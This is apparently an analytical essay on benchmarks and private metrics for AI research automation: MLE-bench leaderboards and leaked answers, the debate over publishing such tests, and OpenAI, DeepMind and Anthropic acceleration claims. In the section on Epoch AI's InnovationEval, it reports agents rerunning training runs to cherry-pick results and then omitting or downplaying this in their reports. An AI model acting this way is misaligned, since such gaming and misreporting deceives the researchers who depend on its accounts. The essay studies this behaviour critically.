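| Famou-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 62.1% | 43.6% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 68.2% | 44.0% |
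| Leeroo, Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 68.2% | 50.7% |
| PiEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 80.3% | 61.3% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3% | 61.3% |
| Disarray, four models | February 2026 | 90.9% | 77.8% |

Chan and colleagues mark agents whose developers say they use leaked test answers, and the top entry, Disarray, carries that mark. Because the mark relies on developers to report this, an unmarked agent may have found the same leaks without anyone noticing. Four of the 75 competitions have known leaks, which can add at most 5.3 points to an agent's score. Disarray leads the best unmarked agents by 16 points, so the known leaks can't explain its whole lead. The rest could come from its combination of four strong models or from leaks that nobody has catalogued, but outsiders can't check because its developers haven't released the code.

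Agents score higher on Lite than on the full set, and Lite scores can hide large differences between them. R&D-Agent with GPT-5, Google's MLE-STAR-Pro 1.5 and Leeroo each won medals in 68.2% of attempts on Lite, but their scores on the full set range from 35.1% to 50.7% because they differ on the harder competitions. Meta's 47.7% for AIRA-dojo is also a Lite score, so comparing it with the 44% that led the full ranking in late 2025 would wrongly put Meta ahead.

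Results from repeated attempts cause a similar confusion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks* reported the 34.1% that o1-preview reached with eight attempts per competition. An agent called Neo later entered the leaderboard with 34.2%, but that figure is an average over single attempts, on which Neo scored about twice as high as o1-preview. Entrants also differ in how long their agents run. PiEvolve scored 52.0% in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24, while MLEvolve reached 61.3% in 12.

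Better models and better scaffolds both contributed to the rise, and Microsoft's entries help to separate their effects. With o1-preview, Microsoft's R&D-Agent scored 22.4% and AIDE scored 17.1%, so changing the scaffold added about five points. R&D-Agent later scored 30.2% with o3 and GPT-4.1, and 35.1% with GPT-5 in half the time. The newer models seem to have added more than the scaffold did, although Microsoft may also have improved the agent between entries. Microsoft has released the code, so others can test this.

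Google's agent MLE-STAR-Pro 1.0 scored 38.7% on 3 November 2025, and version 1.5 scored 44.0% on 25 November, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also doubled the running time from 12 hours to 24, so the five extra points don't show how much the agent improved. Almost all of the gain came from the medium and hard competitions, and the Lite score rose by only a point and a half.

Basic facts about other entries are uncertain. Famou-Agent's score rose from 43.6% in October 2025 to 59.6% in December, but sources disagree about which model the December version used. The leaderboard lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently the same model as in October, while Hambardzumyan and colleagues list Gemini 3.0 Pro. If the leaderboard is right, the rise would be the best example of progress from scaffolding alone. Of the 20 entries since OpenAI's own, 12 come without source code, and Neo's developers don't disclose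 which language model they used.

### OpenAI's own use of the scores

OpenAI set up the ranking, but its only entries are the six baselines from October 2024, all with scaffolds that other people wrote. Chan and colleagues released the code to help researchers understand what agents can do in machine-learning engineering, whereas Toledo and colleagues set out to make agents better at it.

Since then, OpenAI has reported its models' results in system cards. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex lists both tests alongside those for biological and cybersecurity risks. This placement is some evidence that OpenAI treated the scores as risk measures and not as product achievements, because a high score in that part of a card is a reason for caution, and a company that wanted to use the score to sell a model would be more likely to put it in the launch announcement. Alibaba's Qwen team, by contrast, included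 its PaperBench score in the table of results it used to present Qwen3.8 in August 2026.

OpenAI has still, on one occasion, put consistent rankings ahead of accurate measurement. Chan and colleagues put off repairing the tasks with leaked answers and asked new entrants to keep including those tasks in their scores. This makes the ranking consistent for competitors, but anyone who reads the same table as a warning about AI capabilities sees scores that include tasks an agent can win by reading a username.

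## Whether publishing these tests speeds up real automation

Since OpenAI released MLE-bench in October 2024, the best score without known use of leaked answers has risen from about 17% to 61%. Critics of such tests worry that publishing them brings AI research automation closer. Their argument has three links:

- Other developers optimise their agents for a published test.
- The methods they find also help with real AI research.
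- Real AI research therefore becomes automated sooner than it would have without the test.

If any of these is false, scores can rise quickly without speeding up automation. Developers clearly optimised for MLE-bench, and Meta designed two agents around it. It is harder to establish whether their methods carry over to real research, and whether the same progress would have happened anyway.

### The complaint and the replies

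A medal rate is of little direct use to a legislator drafting a law, but it is very useful to someone building an AI researcher, who can see from the results where the system needs work. Some people who work on AI safety therefore don't regard these tests as safety work. They point out that machine-learning researchers have long made progress by competing on benchmarks, usually citing ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a podcast interview with a founder of METR, Filan remarks that a benchmark like ImageNet can set the direction of a field.

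Defenders of the tests reply that people need to be able to measure a danger before they can act on it. For example, a government that wants stricter rules once AI can do research needs some way to tell when that has happened. Many officials also doubt that AI will matter much, and a public record of rising scores might persuade them in a way predictions can't. Defenders also argue that AI companies already know roughly how good their models are, so publishing the tests mostly informs everyone else.

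The defence works better for some dangers than for others. A company gains little by advertising that its model is good at helping people make viruses, so it is unlikely to treat a test of that ability as a target for progress. Cybersecurity is less clear-cut, because a model that finds flaws in software is also useful to the people who fix them. AI research is the hardest case, because OpenAI has announced target dates for automating it. Some people who support testing for dangerous abilities make an exception for automated research, and consider publishing tests for it much riskier than publishing tests for bioweapons or cybercrime.

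The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, questions the other half of the defence, that the tests do much good. He judges proposed safety tests by whether researchers can measure the ability rigorously, whether the test gives useful information over a wide range of ability, whether the ability is clearly worrying, and whether a high score would prompt a useful response.

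MLE-bench does fairly well on the first two. It borrows its medal rules from Kaggle, which leaves few chances to design a preferred result, and its scores rose for more than a year before OpenAI decided that some tasks had become too easy. Ngo's warning that every arbitrary choice adds another way to get a preferred result applies more to PaperBench, because people chose the weight of every requirement in its rubrics. Better design can't remove another problem with both tests. Ngo expects predictions of a model's scientific or economic impact to fail often if they rest only on tests of the model.

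On the third criterion, Ngo argues that automated machine-learning research worries only people who already believe that AI threatens human survival, and that even they don't think the danger depends on it. Daniel Eth disagreed in a reply to Ngo's thread. He thinks that most people who dismiss the danger do so because it sounds like science fiction, and that it will sound less so once AI is visibly doing AI researchers' work. If Eth is right, though, the automation itself could change people's minds while a benchmark score might not. Ngo likewise expects product releases, demonstrations and small accidents to prompt more action than tests do.

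The fourth criterion counts most against the two OpenAI tests, because neither specifies a score at which someone should act. OpenAI's record gives little sign that the scores changed its decisions.

### A funder asks whether it is doing harm

The same dispute came up before either test existed. In November 2023 Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for new tests of AI agents. It argued that many experts thought agents would acquire extreme capabilities within years, yet almost no benchmark measured progress towards them. The programme officer in charge expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but believed that better information and precautions tied to measured abilities would more than make up for it.

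To check this judgement, the officer surveyed 47 senior people who had spent years working on the risk of an AI catastrophe. The worry was the "unilateralist's curse": when many people are each able to take a risky step alone, the one who is most optimistic about it will take it, even if most of the others think it a mistake. Thirty people answered. Asked whether the call for proposals would do more good than harm, they gave these answers:

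| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn. One of those without an overall view feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for responding when a test revealed a dangerous ability. Another, who leaned positive, thought the answer depended on how much of the money would go into building more capable agents. The call ruled out projects meant to build such agents.

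The survey has obvious weaknesses. It was not anonymous, and the respondents knew that the person asking wanted to go ahead and had influence over funding in their field. Seventeen people did not reply, but even if all of them had objected, 25 of the 47 people asked would still have been in favour.

The survey result supports MLE-bench and PaperBench less than it may seem to, because the survey asked about a wide range of tests, and a funder that wants warning of dangerous AI has different aims from a company that also wants to build it. One respondent was more confident about tests of specific dangers than about tests of general usefulness, partly because work on specific dangers does less to advance AI overall.

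Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, a later call for proposals, gives some evidence that such tests can be useful. According to the funder, the British and American government institutes that test AI used LAB-Bench, a biology test, and Cybench, a hacking test, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. The call still lists AI research among the abilities to be tested, and it asks for tests hard enough to "rule in" a risk, so that a high score would be compelling evidence of danger.

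### Agents on medical scans

To measure directly how well benchmark methods carry over to real AI research, researchers would need to spend some months raising an agent's MLE-bench score, then compare the old and new versions on real research, using the same model for both. The tests published so far measure how well agents do on harder or less familiar work, which is easier to do.

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) is a test in the MLE-bench format, built from medical imaging competitions. Its 20 tasks include outlining stroke damage on a brain scan and finding abnormal teeth on an X-ray. The researchers ran three scaffolds known from MLE-bench, mostly with GPT-5, and gave each 24 hours per task. The agents had a script for scoring their own attempts and much larger GPUs than in OpenAI's standard MLE-bench setup.

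| Scaffold | Average percentile | Tasks with a percentile of zero or no valid submission |
|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | 12.15% | 11 of 20 |
| AIDE | 9.05% | 11 of 20 |
| ML-Master | 4.53% | 13 of 20 |

The percentiles make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. Kenia and colleagues compared them with only the top ten human entries in each competition, or fewer where fewer scores were available. An agent's percentile is

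percentile = 1 − (rank − 1) / number of human entries

so an agent that comes eleventh, behind ten excellent teams, scores zero even if it would have beaten a hundred others. An MLE-bench medal is easier to earn, since in a small competition the top 40% of all teams get one.

Many of the raw scores were poor. In the stroke task, the winning outlines scored 0.79 for overlap with outlines drawn by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The best agent scored 0.04. On a task to outline tissue in very large microscope images, two of the three agents scored zero for overlap and the third produced no valid entry.

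Kenia and colleagues also tested whether the agents simply lacked medical knowledge. For each of ten medical competitions in MLE-bench, they gave the agents the winning team's report on its method. AIDE did better with the report in four competitions, did worse in five, and produced no valid entry with or without it in one. Kenia and colleagues concluded that the agents could not do the engineering needed to adapt and debug a medical imaging system, even when they knew what to build.

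R&D-Agent's lead over AIDE is the closest thing in these results to a measure of transfer. R&D-Agent beats AIDE by about five points on MLE-bench when both use o1-preview, and it was about three percentile points ahead on the medical tasks. But 2.4 points of the medical lead come from a single task on tumours, where R&D-Agent reached the 58th percentile and AIDE the 10th, so one lucky run could account for most of that lead.

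Medical imaging is also quite different from the work the acceleration argument is about. AI companies train language models on text and code, and an agent that is useless with brain scans could still speed up that work.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has tested something closer to the research done at an AI company. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report the first results from InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a new way to improve a language model that has finished its main training. The agent has to think of an idea, implement it, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Its method should beat a strong existing one, and the researchers compare the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

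GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, more than the 1,800 that a full pass through MLE-bench can take. Fable 5 made no real improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method, but its own method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from lucky reruns, the figure fell to 15%.

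The agents also exaggerated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which can make a useless method look good. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand, which uses up some of the human time that automation is supposed to save.

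Newer models that came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when the researchers gave it the paper's full text.

This agrees with what Kenia and colleagues found when they gave agents the winners' reports. Both times, agents given the idea could not make it work as well as its inventors did. This is partly reassuring, because it means good ideas alone would not automate research. But when developers optimise for MLE-bench and PaperBench, they are working on agents' ability to make ideas work. If making ideas work is the main obstacle, better engineering agents could speed up research considerably, even if people kept supplying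 the ideas.

Owen and Bye call the results early. The results cover a single invention, which was good enough to publish, and two agents that had not seen the paper. A typical week at an AI company includes many smaller improvements that an agent might find more easily.

### Forty-five research tasks from Scale AI

RSI Bench, which the data company Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, covers more kinds of work. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks in 10 areas, such as choosing training data and making models run faster. As Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, explain, the agent starts with a working solution and up to 12 hours on an H100 GPU to improve it. A program then scores the new version on a hidden test by how much of the remaining distance to a perfect result it has covered:

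score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

In one task, the starting solution solves 11% of the problems. An agent that reaches 74% has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points, so it scores 71%. An agent that does worse than the starting solution gets a negative score.

Scale tested 13 models, with three attempts per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, averaging 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, from earlier in the autumn, scored 24.9%. Agents made the most progress on infrastructure and on improving models after their main training. On pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

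These scores don't mean that AI can do 30% of AI research, because Scale admits a task only if its reviewers find it still hard for the best models. Work that agents already do well is therefore missing from the average. The scoring is also strict. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible result, where loss measures how badly a model predicts, and no model can predict real text perfectly. If an agent reduced the loss on a pre-training task from 3.0 to 2.85, it would score only 5%, although a company might be very pleased with the improvement. The 6.2% is therefore weaker evidence that agents are bad at pre-training than it first appears.

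Scale sells training data and testing services to AI developers, so it gains if they conclude that their agents still need practice on difficult research tasks. It also gains from owning a leaderboard that they want to climb, and RSI Bench may itself become a target for developers. This commercial interest is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and Scale took some care over them, for example by having agents try to cheat the grading program before it accepts a task. But the claim that current agents "fall well short" of recursive self-improvement comes from a company that benefits if developers keep trying to close the gap.

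### How much carries over

All three tests show that the agents were far from automating research at the time. They don't show whether optimising for MLE-bench helped, because an agent can improve a great deal and still score badly.

Much of the benchmark work will probably lose its value, because developers raised their MLE-bench scores partly by building better scaffolds, and Brilliantov and colleagues found that newer models need scaffolds less. A search method that compensated for o1-preview's weaknesses may be useless to a company whose model no longer has them.

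Some lessons should last longer because they don't depend on a particular model or on Kaggle. Meta's team found that an agent improves more reliably when it can't see the answers used to score its experiments, and that parallel agents do better when they can build on each other's attempts. Training a model on many benchmark tasks could also have a lasting effect, since the skill becomes part of the model.

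Any speedup also depends on the type of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which draws on two case studies, notes that agents now make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that the tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks of this kind. An agent tuned on such tasks will probably improve most at other tasks with a clear score, and less at choosing a research question or noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing. But AI companies have plenty of work with a clear score. For example, OpenAI's own tests measure how well agents speed up chip programs and small training runs. Consistent with this, infrastructure, where progress is often easy to measure, was one of the areas in which agents did best on RSI Bench.

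The methods probably carry over in part, more to the engineering inside AI research than to the research itself, but nobody has measured how much.

### What would have happened anyway

The most common defence of publication is that AI companies would improve their agents with or without a public test. Coefficient Giving says that AI developers have strong economic incentives to make their models better at AI research, because this would speed up their own progress. OpenAI, for example, could use MLE-bench without publishing it, so publication can only have sped up other developers, or OpenAI through what it learned from them.

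Some companies were already trying to automate machine learning work, as Weco AI was with AIDE. Kaggle's data and rankings were public, so another team willing to screen the competitions and rebuild the test data could have built something similar to MLE-bench. PaperBench would have been harder to reproduce because its rubrics took so much expert time.

In 2024, METR's Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Filan that there was little evidence of companies having really good benchmarks that they kept private, although they might. Building one is tedious, because it involves organising many people and finding all the ways in which a dataset is broken, and Barnes thought most researchers would rather do something else. If companies did lack good benchmarks at the time, a free, carefully checked test was useful even to the large ones.

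Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now have their own internal tests of research work, so they would lose little if a public test disappeared. Smaller developers and universities would lose more, and they publish many of the methods that the large companies can read. Microsoft has also released the code for R&D-Agent, and Meta has described its agents in detail. A public test can therefore affect the leading companies indirectly, even if their own staff never run it.

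How often a developer can use a test matters as much as whether the test is public. If an outside group runs a private test once on each finished model, developers learn too little from it to guide their daily work. Developers can use MLE-bench to evaluate every change to an agent, because any of them can run and grade it.

### Weighing the warning against the speed-up

Publishing a test is worthwhile, on safety grounds, if the value of the earlier warning is greater than the cost of the speed-up. The two sides can be written as

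a × W × V > G × t × n × C

The left side represents the warning. *W* is how many months earlier people learn about a danger, *a* is the chance that somebody does something useful about it, and *V* is the value of each month of warning used. The right side represents the speed-up. *G* is how many months of development other teams direct at the test, *t* is how useful that work is for real AI research compared with doing such research directly, and *n* is the share of the work that would not have happened otherwise. *C* is the harm from losing one month of preparation.

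The numbers that follow are invented, to show how the verdict depends on the assumptions. Suppose the test gives six months of extra warning and there is a 10% chance that anybody acts on it. Suppose other teams aim 12 months of work at the test, the work is 20% as useful for real research, and 10% of it would not have happened otherwise. If *V* and *C* are both 1, then

- value of the warning: 0.10 × 6 × 1 = 0.60
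- cost of the speed-up: 12 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.24

Publishing brings automation forward by 0.24 months, or about a week, and is worth it. It would not be worth it if *n* were above 25%, *t* were above 50%, or *a* were below 4%. Each of these thresholds differs from the guessed value by a factor of 2.5, so the dispute is about which of the three guesses could easily be wrong by that much.

The builder could also publish the scores but not the tasks. Suppose other teams then do only one month of work aimed at the test instead of 12, but the chance that anybody acts on the warning halves because outsiders can't check the tasks. The table shows the value of the warning minus the harm from the speed-up for both policies.

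| Invented assumption | Publish tasks and answers | Hold the tasks back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | +0.36 | +0.28 |
| Half the work would not have happened otherwise | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| The work is 60% as useful for real research | −0.12 | +0.24 |
| The chance of action is 3% (1.5% if held back) | −0.06 | +0.07 |

With these numbers, full publication is slightly better when everything goes well and much worse when the other teams' work makes a real difference. Holding the tasks back does more good than harm in every row, though this depends on the guess that secrecy only halves the chance of action. If nobody believed a score they couldn't check, the warning would have no value.

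The real values of *n* and *a* are especially uncertain. Nobody can observe what Meta or Microsoft would have built without MLE-bench, so *n* is hard to estimate. OpenAI's record suggests that *a* is low for its own decisions, but the scores may have influenced officials or researchers elsewhere.

People also disagree about *V* and *C*, and experiments can't settle the disagreement. The survey respondent who saw no workable plan for responding to a warning would set *V* close to zero, which would make publication only harmful. Meta's researchers want AI to speed up science, so they might count a month of faster progress as a benefit. *C* would then be negative, and they would favor publishing in every row of the table.

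PaperBenchX withheld most of its tasks, and Coefficient Giving wants the tests it funds to include private tasks so that researchers can measure the difference between public and private scores. Other developers can't tune their agents to OpenAI's held-out PaperBench papers, but OpenAI can run those papers as often as it likes on a model it is trying to improve. Preventing that would require an outside group to run the test and limit how often each company could see its score.

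## Private measures and who judges that the goal is met

When OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built its AI research intern, its evidence was data on how its own staff use agents. It cited no score from MLE-bench, PaperBench or any other published test. Private measures like these avoid the main objection to publishing tests, which is that rivals can tune their agents to them. But outsiders can't rerun the measurements, so OpenAI judges whether it has met the goal it set for itself.

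### The definition of an intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's Pachocki spoke of interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". The company later defined the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. This definition describes what the system can do, and a system could meet it without speeding up researchers' work. For example, an agent that completes a two-day task saves no time if a researcher spends one day writing the instructions and another checking the result.

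OpenAI wrote that its findings matched many staff members' impression that agents were speeding up research. It warned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its individual metrics, and it gave no estimate of the overall speed-up.

The technology site Gear Live (2026) objected that one company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. It also noted that the definition covers only well-defined tasks that a person steers and that take days, not months. The claim is therefore modest and quite possibly true, but judging it depends on measures that each have a weakness.

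### Running time and spending

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that the agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. However, the figure measures running time, not output. An agent that repeats a failing training run for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that finds the bug in that time. Agents trying the same idea in parallel also count separately.

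Two days after the announcement, OpenAI used the 3.1 figure again in an essay for business customers, as an example of how more capable models make more work worth doing. OpenAI sells agents by usage, so it has a commercial reason to show that its own staff use them heavily. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but OpenAI is unlikely to be neutral about whether a high number is good.

Spending has the same weakness as running time. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, and staff with nearly free access may use agents for work that they would never pay for.

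### Experiments per researcher

The second measure is the number of experiments per person among the staff who run them. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It rose alongside the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown a lot. Researchers with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without help from AI. Mink makes the same point in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* and adds that OpenAI had no controlled comparison, such as similar teams working with and without agents.

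Running more experiments also does not necessarily speed up progress, because other parts of the job can limit it. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half choosing ideas and interpreting results. If agents make the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 55% of a week, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

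Kwa, a METR researcher, applied this reasoning to Anthropic's figures on how much code its staff produce. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can't raise total code output above a fixed ceiling. A rise beyond that ceiling would mean either that the other work has also sped up or that people now write code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort. Output figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

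Some of OpenAI's less formal evidence is harder to dismiss. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. Researchers had no reason to skip office hours just to improve a metric, so these declines probably reflect real help from agents, though only with troubleshooting.

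### Success as judged by an AI classifier

The third measure comes closest to testing the definition. OpenAI had an AI agent sort researchers' delegated tasks by how long each would have taken a person and judge whether each one succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across the groups. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

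An AI judge can be wrong, as PaperBench's was on about one requirement in six, and here a classifier estimates both whether a task succeeded and how difficult it was. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. If uncertain outcomes become rarer as agents get better at documenting their work, the reported rate can change even if the true rate doesn't.

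The need for intervention is consistent with the claim, because OpenAI's intern works "under human direction". But the written results don't include a success rate for tasks that take a few days, the length given in the definition. Readers have to infer performance on those tasks from shorter ones on which people usually had to step in.

### The November update

OpenAI published a second report on 18 November 2026. OpenAI sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and included a capability index of its own among the outputs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures, which can be set beside the earlier ones:

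| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily agent use at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

Success without human help is a stricter standard than success with it, so the first two rows are a better guide to automation than anything in the September report. In those rows, agents still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone, a month after OpenAI announced its intern.

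OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks had changed, and the effect could be large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. Suppose these were the only two kinds of task. If researchers raised the share of checks from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers will naturally delegate more of the tasks they learn agents are good at, which is useful to them even if the agents haven't improved.

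OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, though the question was hypothetical. In interviews, staff criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. If so, agents have begun to contribute to the choice of ideas, and none of the three main measures would detect this.

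### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's experience shows why heavy use of agents is weak evidence of faster progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index, which measures output, had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

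The comparison is limited because the companies use different indices and may have different bottlenecks. DeepMind's account also changed. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Outsiders don't have the data to reconcile this with DeepMind's earlier statement.

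Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, the share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one example, it diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The index weights tasks by the time they would take a human, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on tasks that people chose to delegate.

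Anthropic also gave METR, an outside group, internal figures on training, computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The public measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The finding therefore has the same weakness as those benchmarks, because progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to open-ended research.

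METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A threshold written in advance

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the version in force since July 2026, a model reaches it when two conditions hold:

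- Overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.
- AI's contribution to research plausibly explains the increase, and not extra computing power or other inputs.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the METR report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. As recently as 1 September, Anthropic had judged that any speed-up was in line with existing trends. Later that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

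Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods, which multiply each other's effects. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which is three times their usual rate. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

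Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment computing power)

Making discoveries two to three times faster with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Easy improvements also run out sooner when discovery speeds up, so Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

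The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and METR has criticised staff reports of this kind before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

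It is easier to hold Anthropic to its threshold than OpenAI to its intern goal. Anthropic wrote down a number and a condition months before its filing, so Cotra could apply the same rule and publicly reach a different answer. Altman and Pachocki gave critics no comparable rule when they set the intern goal.

### What secrecy protects

Private measures have two advantages over a public test. A rival can't download OpenAI's delegated tasks, rerun an agent on them and keep the version that scores best. The tasks also come from real work, with unclear instructions and unfamiliar internal systems, so a good result means more than a Kaggle medal.

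Companies' private measures can also include models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that one model had brought a jump in ability but the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration became clear once METR added the internal models. Public tests run only on released models would have warned of it late or not at all.

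A company can also disclose things that no benchmark measures. In August, after OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra model to more secure research environments, the computing power allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Expanded work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This suggests that restricting one model mostly redirects the effort, which is useful evidence for anyone designing a rule to slow AI research.

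Secrecy does not stop OpenAI from using its own measures to find the kinds of task its agents fail at and train them to do better. OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks is a better progress target than MLE-bench, because each improvement directly helps its own researchers. Keeping the measure private slows everyone else relative to OpenAI, which helps safety only if OpenAI is more careful than its rivals.

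With private measures, outsiders must trust the company's choice of numbers, including which months it compares and which categories it leaves out. Anthropic's redactions show that this is hard to fix, because the details others need to check a claim of faster research can also help them do research faster.

### Tests by bodies that don't build the systems

An independent body can instead write the test and also give it to people. METR did this with *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven machine-learning research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a chip program or repairing a damaged component of a language model. Each task has a starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution, which scores 1. An agent or a person can submit any improvement, and scores above 1 if it beats the reference.

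Wijk and colleagues had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Readers can compare the agents' scores with what skilled people achieved on the same task in the same time, which they can't do with OpenAI's 46%. The models are from 2024, though, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

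Human comparisons also get more expensive as agents improve. If a system can do work that takes a person a week, each expert attempt costs a week's pay, and the tester needs many attempts. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks whose length METR had to estimate. Its full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

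The update also tests research judgment, which MLE-bench and PaperBench barely measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are poor progress targets because a developer can't train on them by running an automatic grader thousands of times. Grading them is also slow and depends on the taste of METR's staff.

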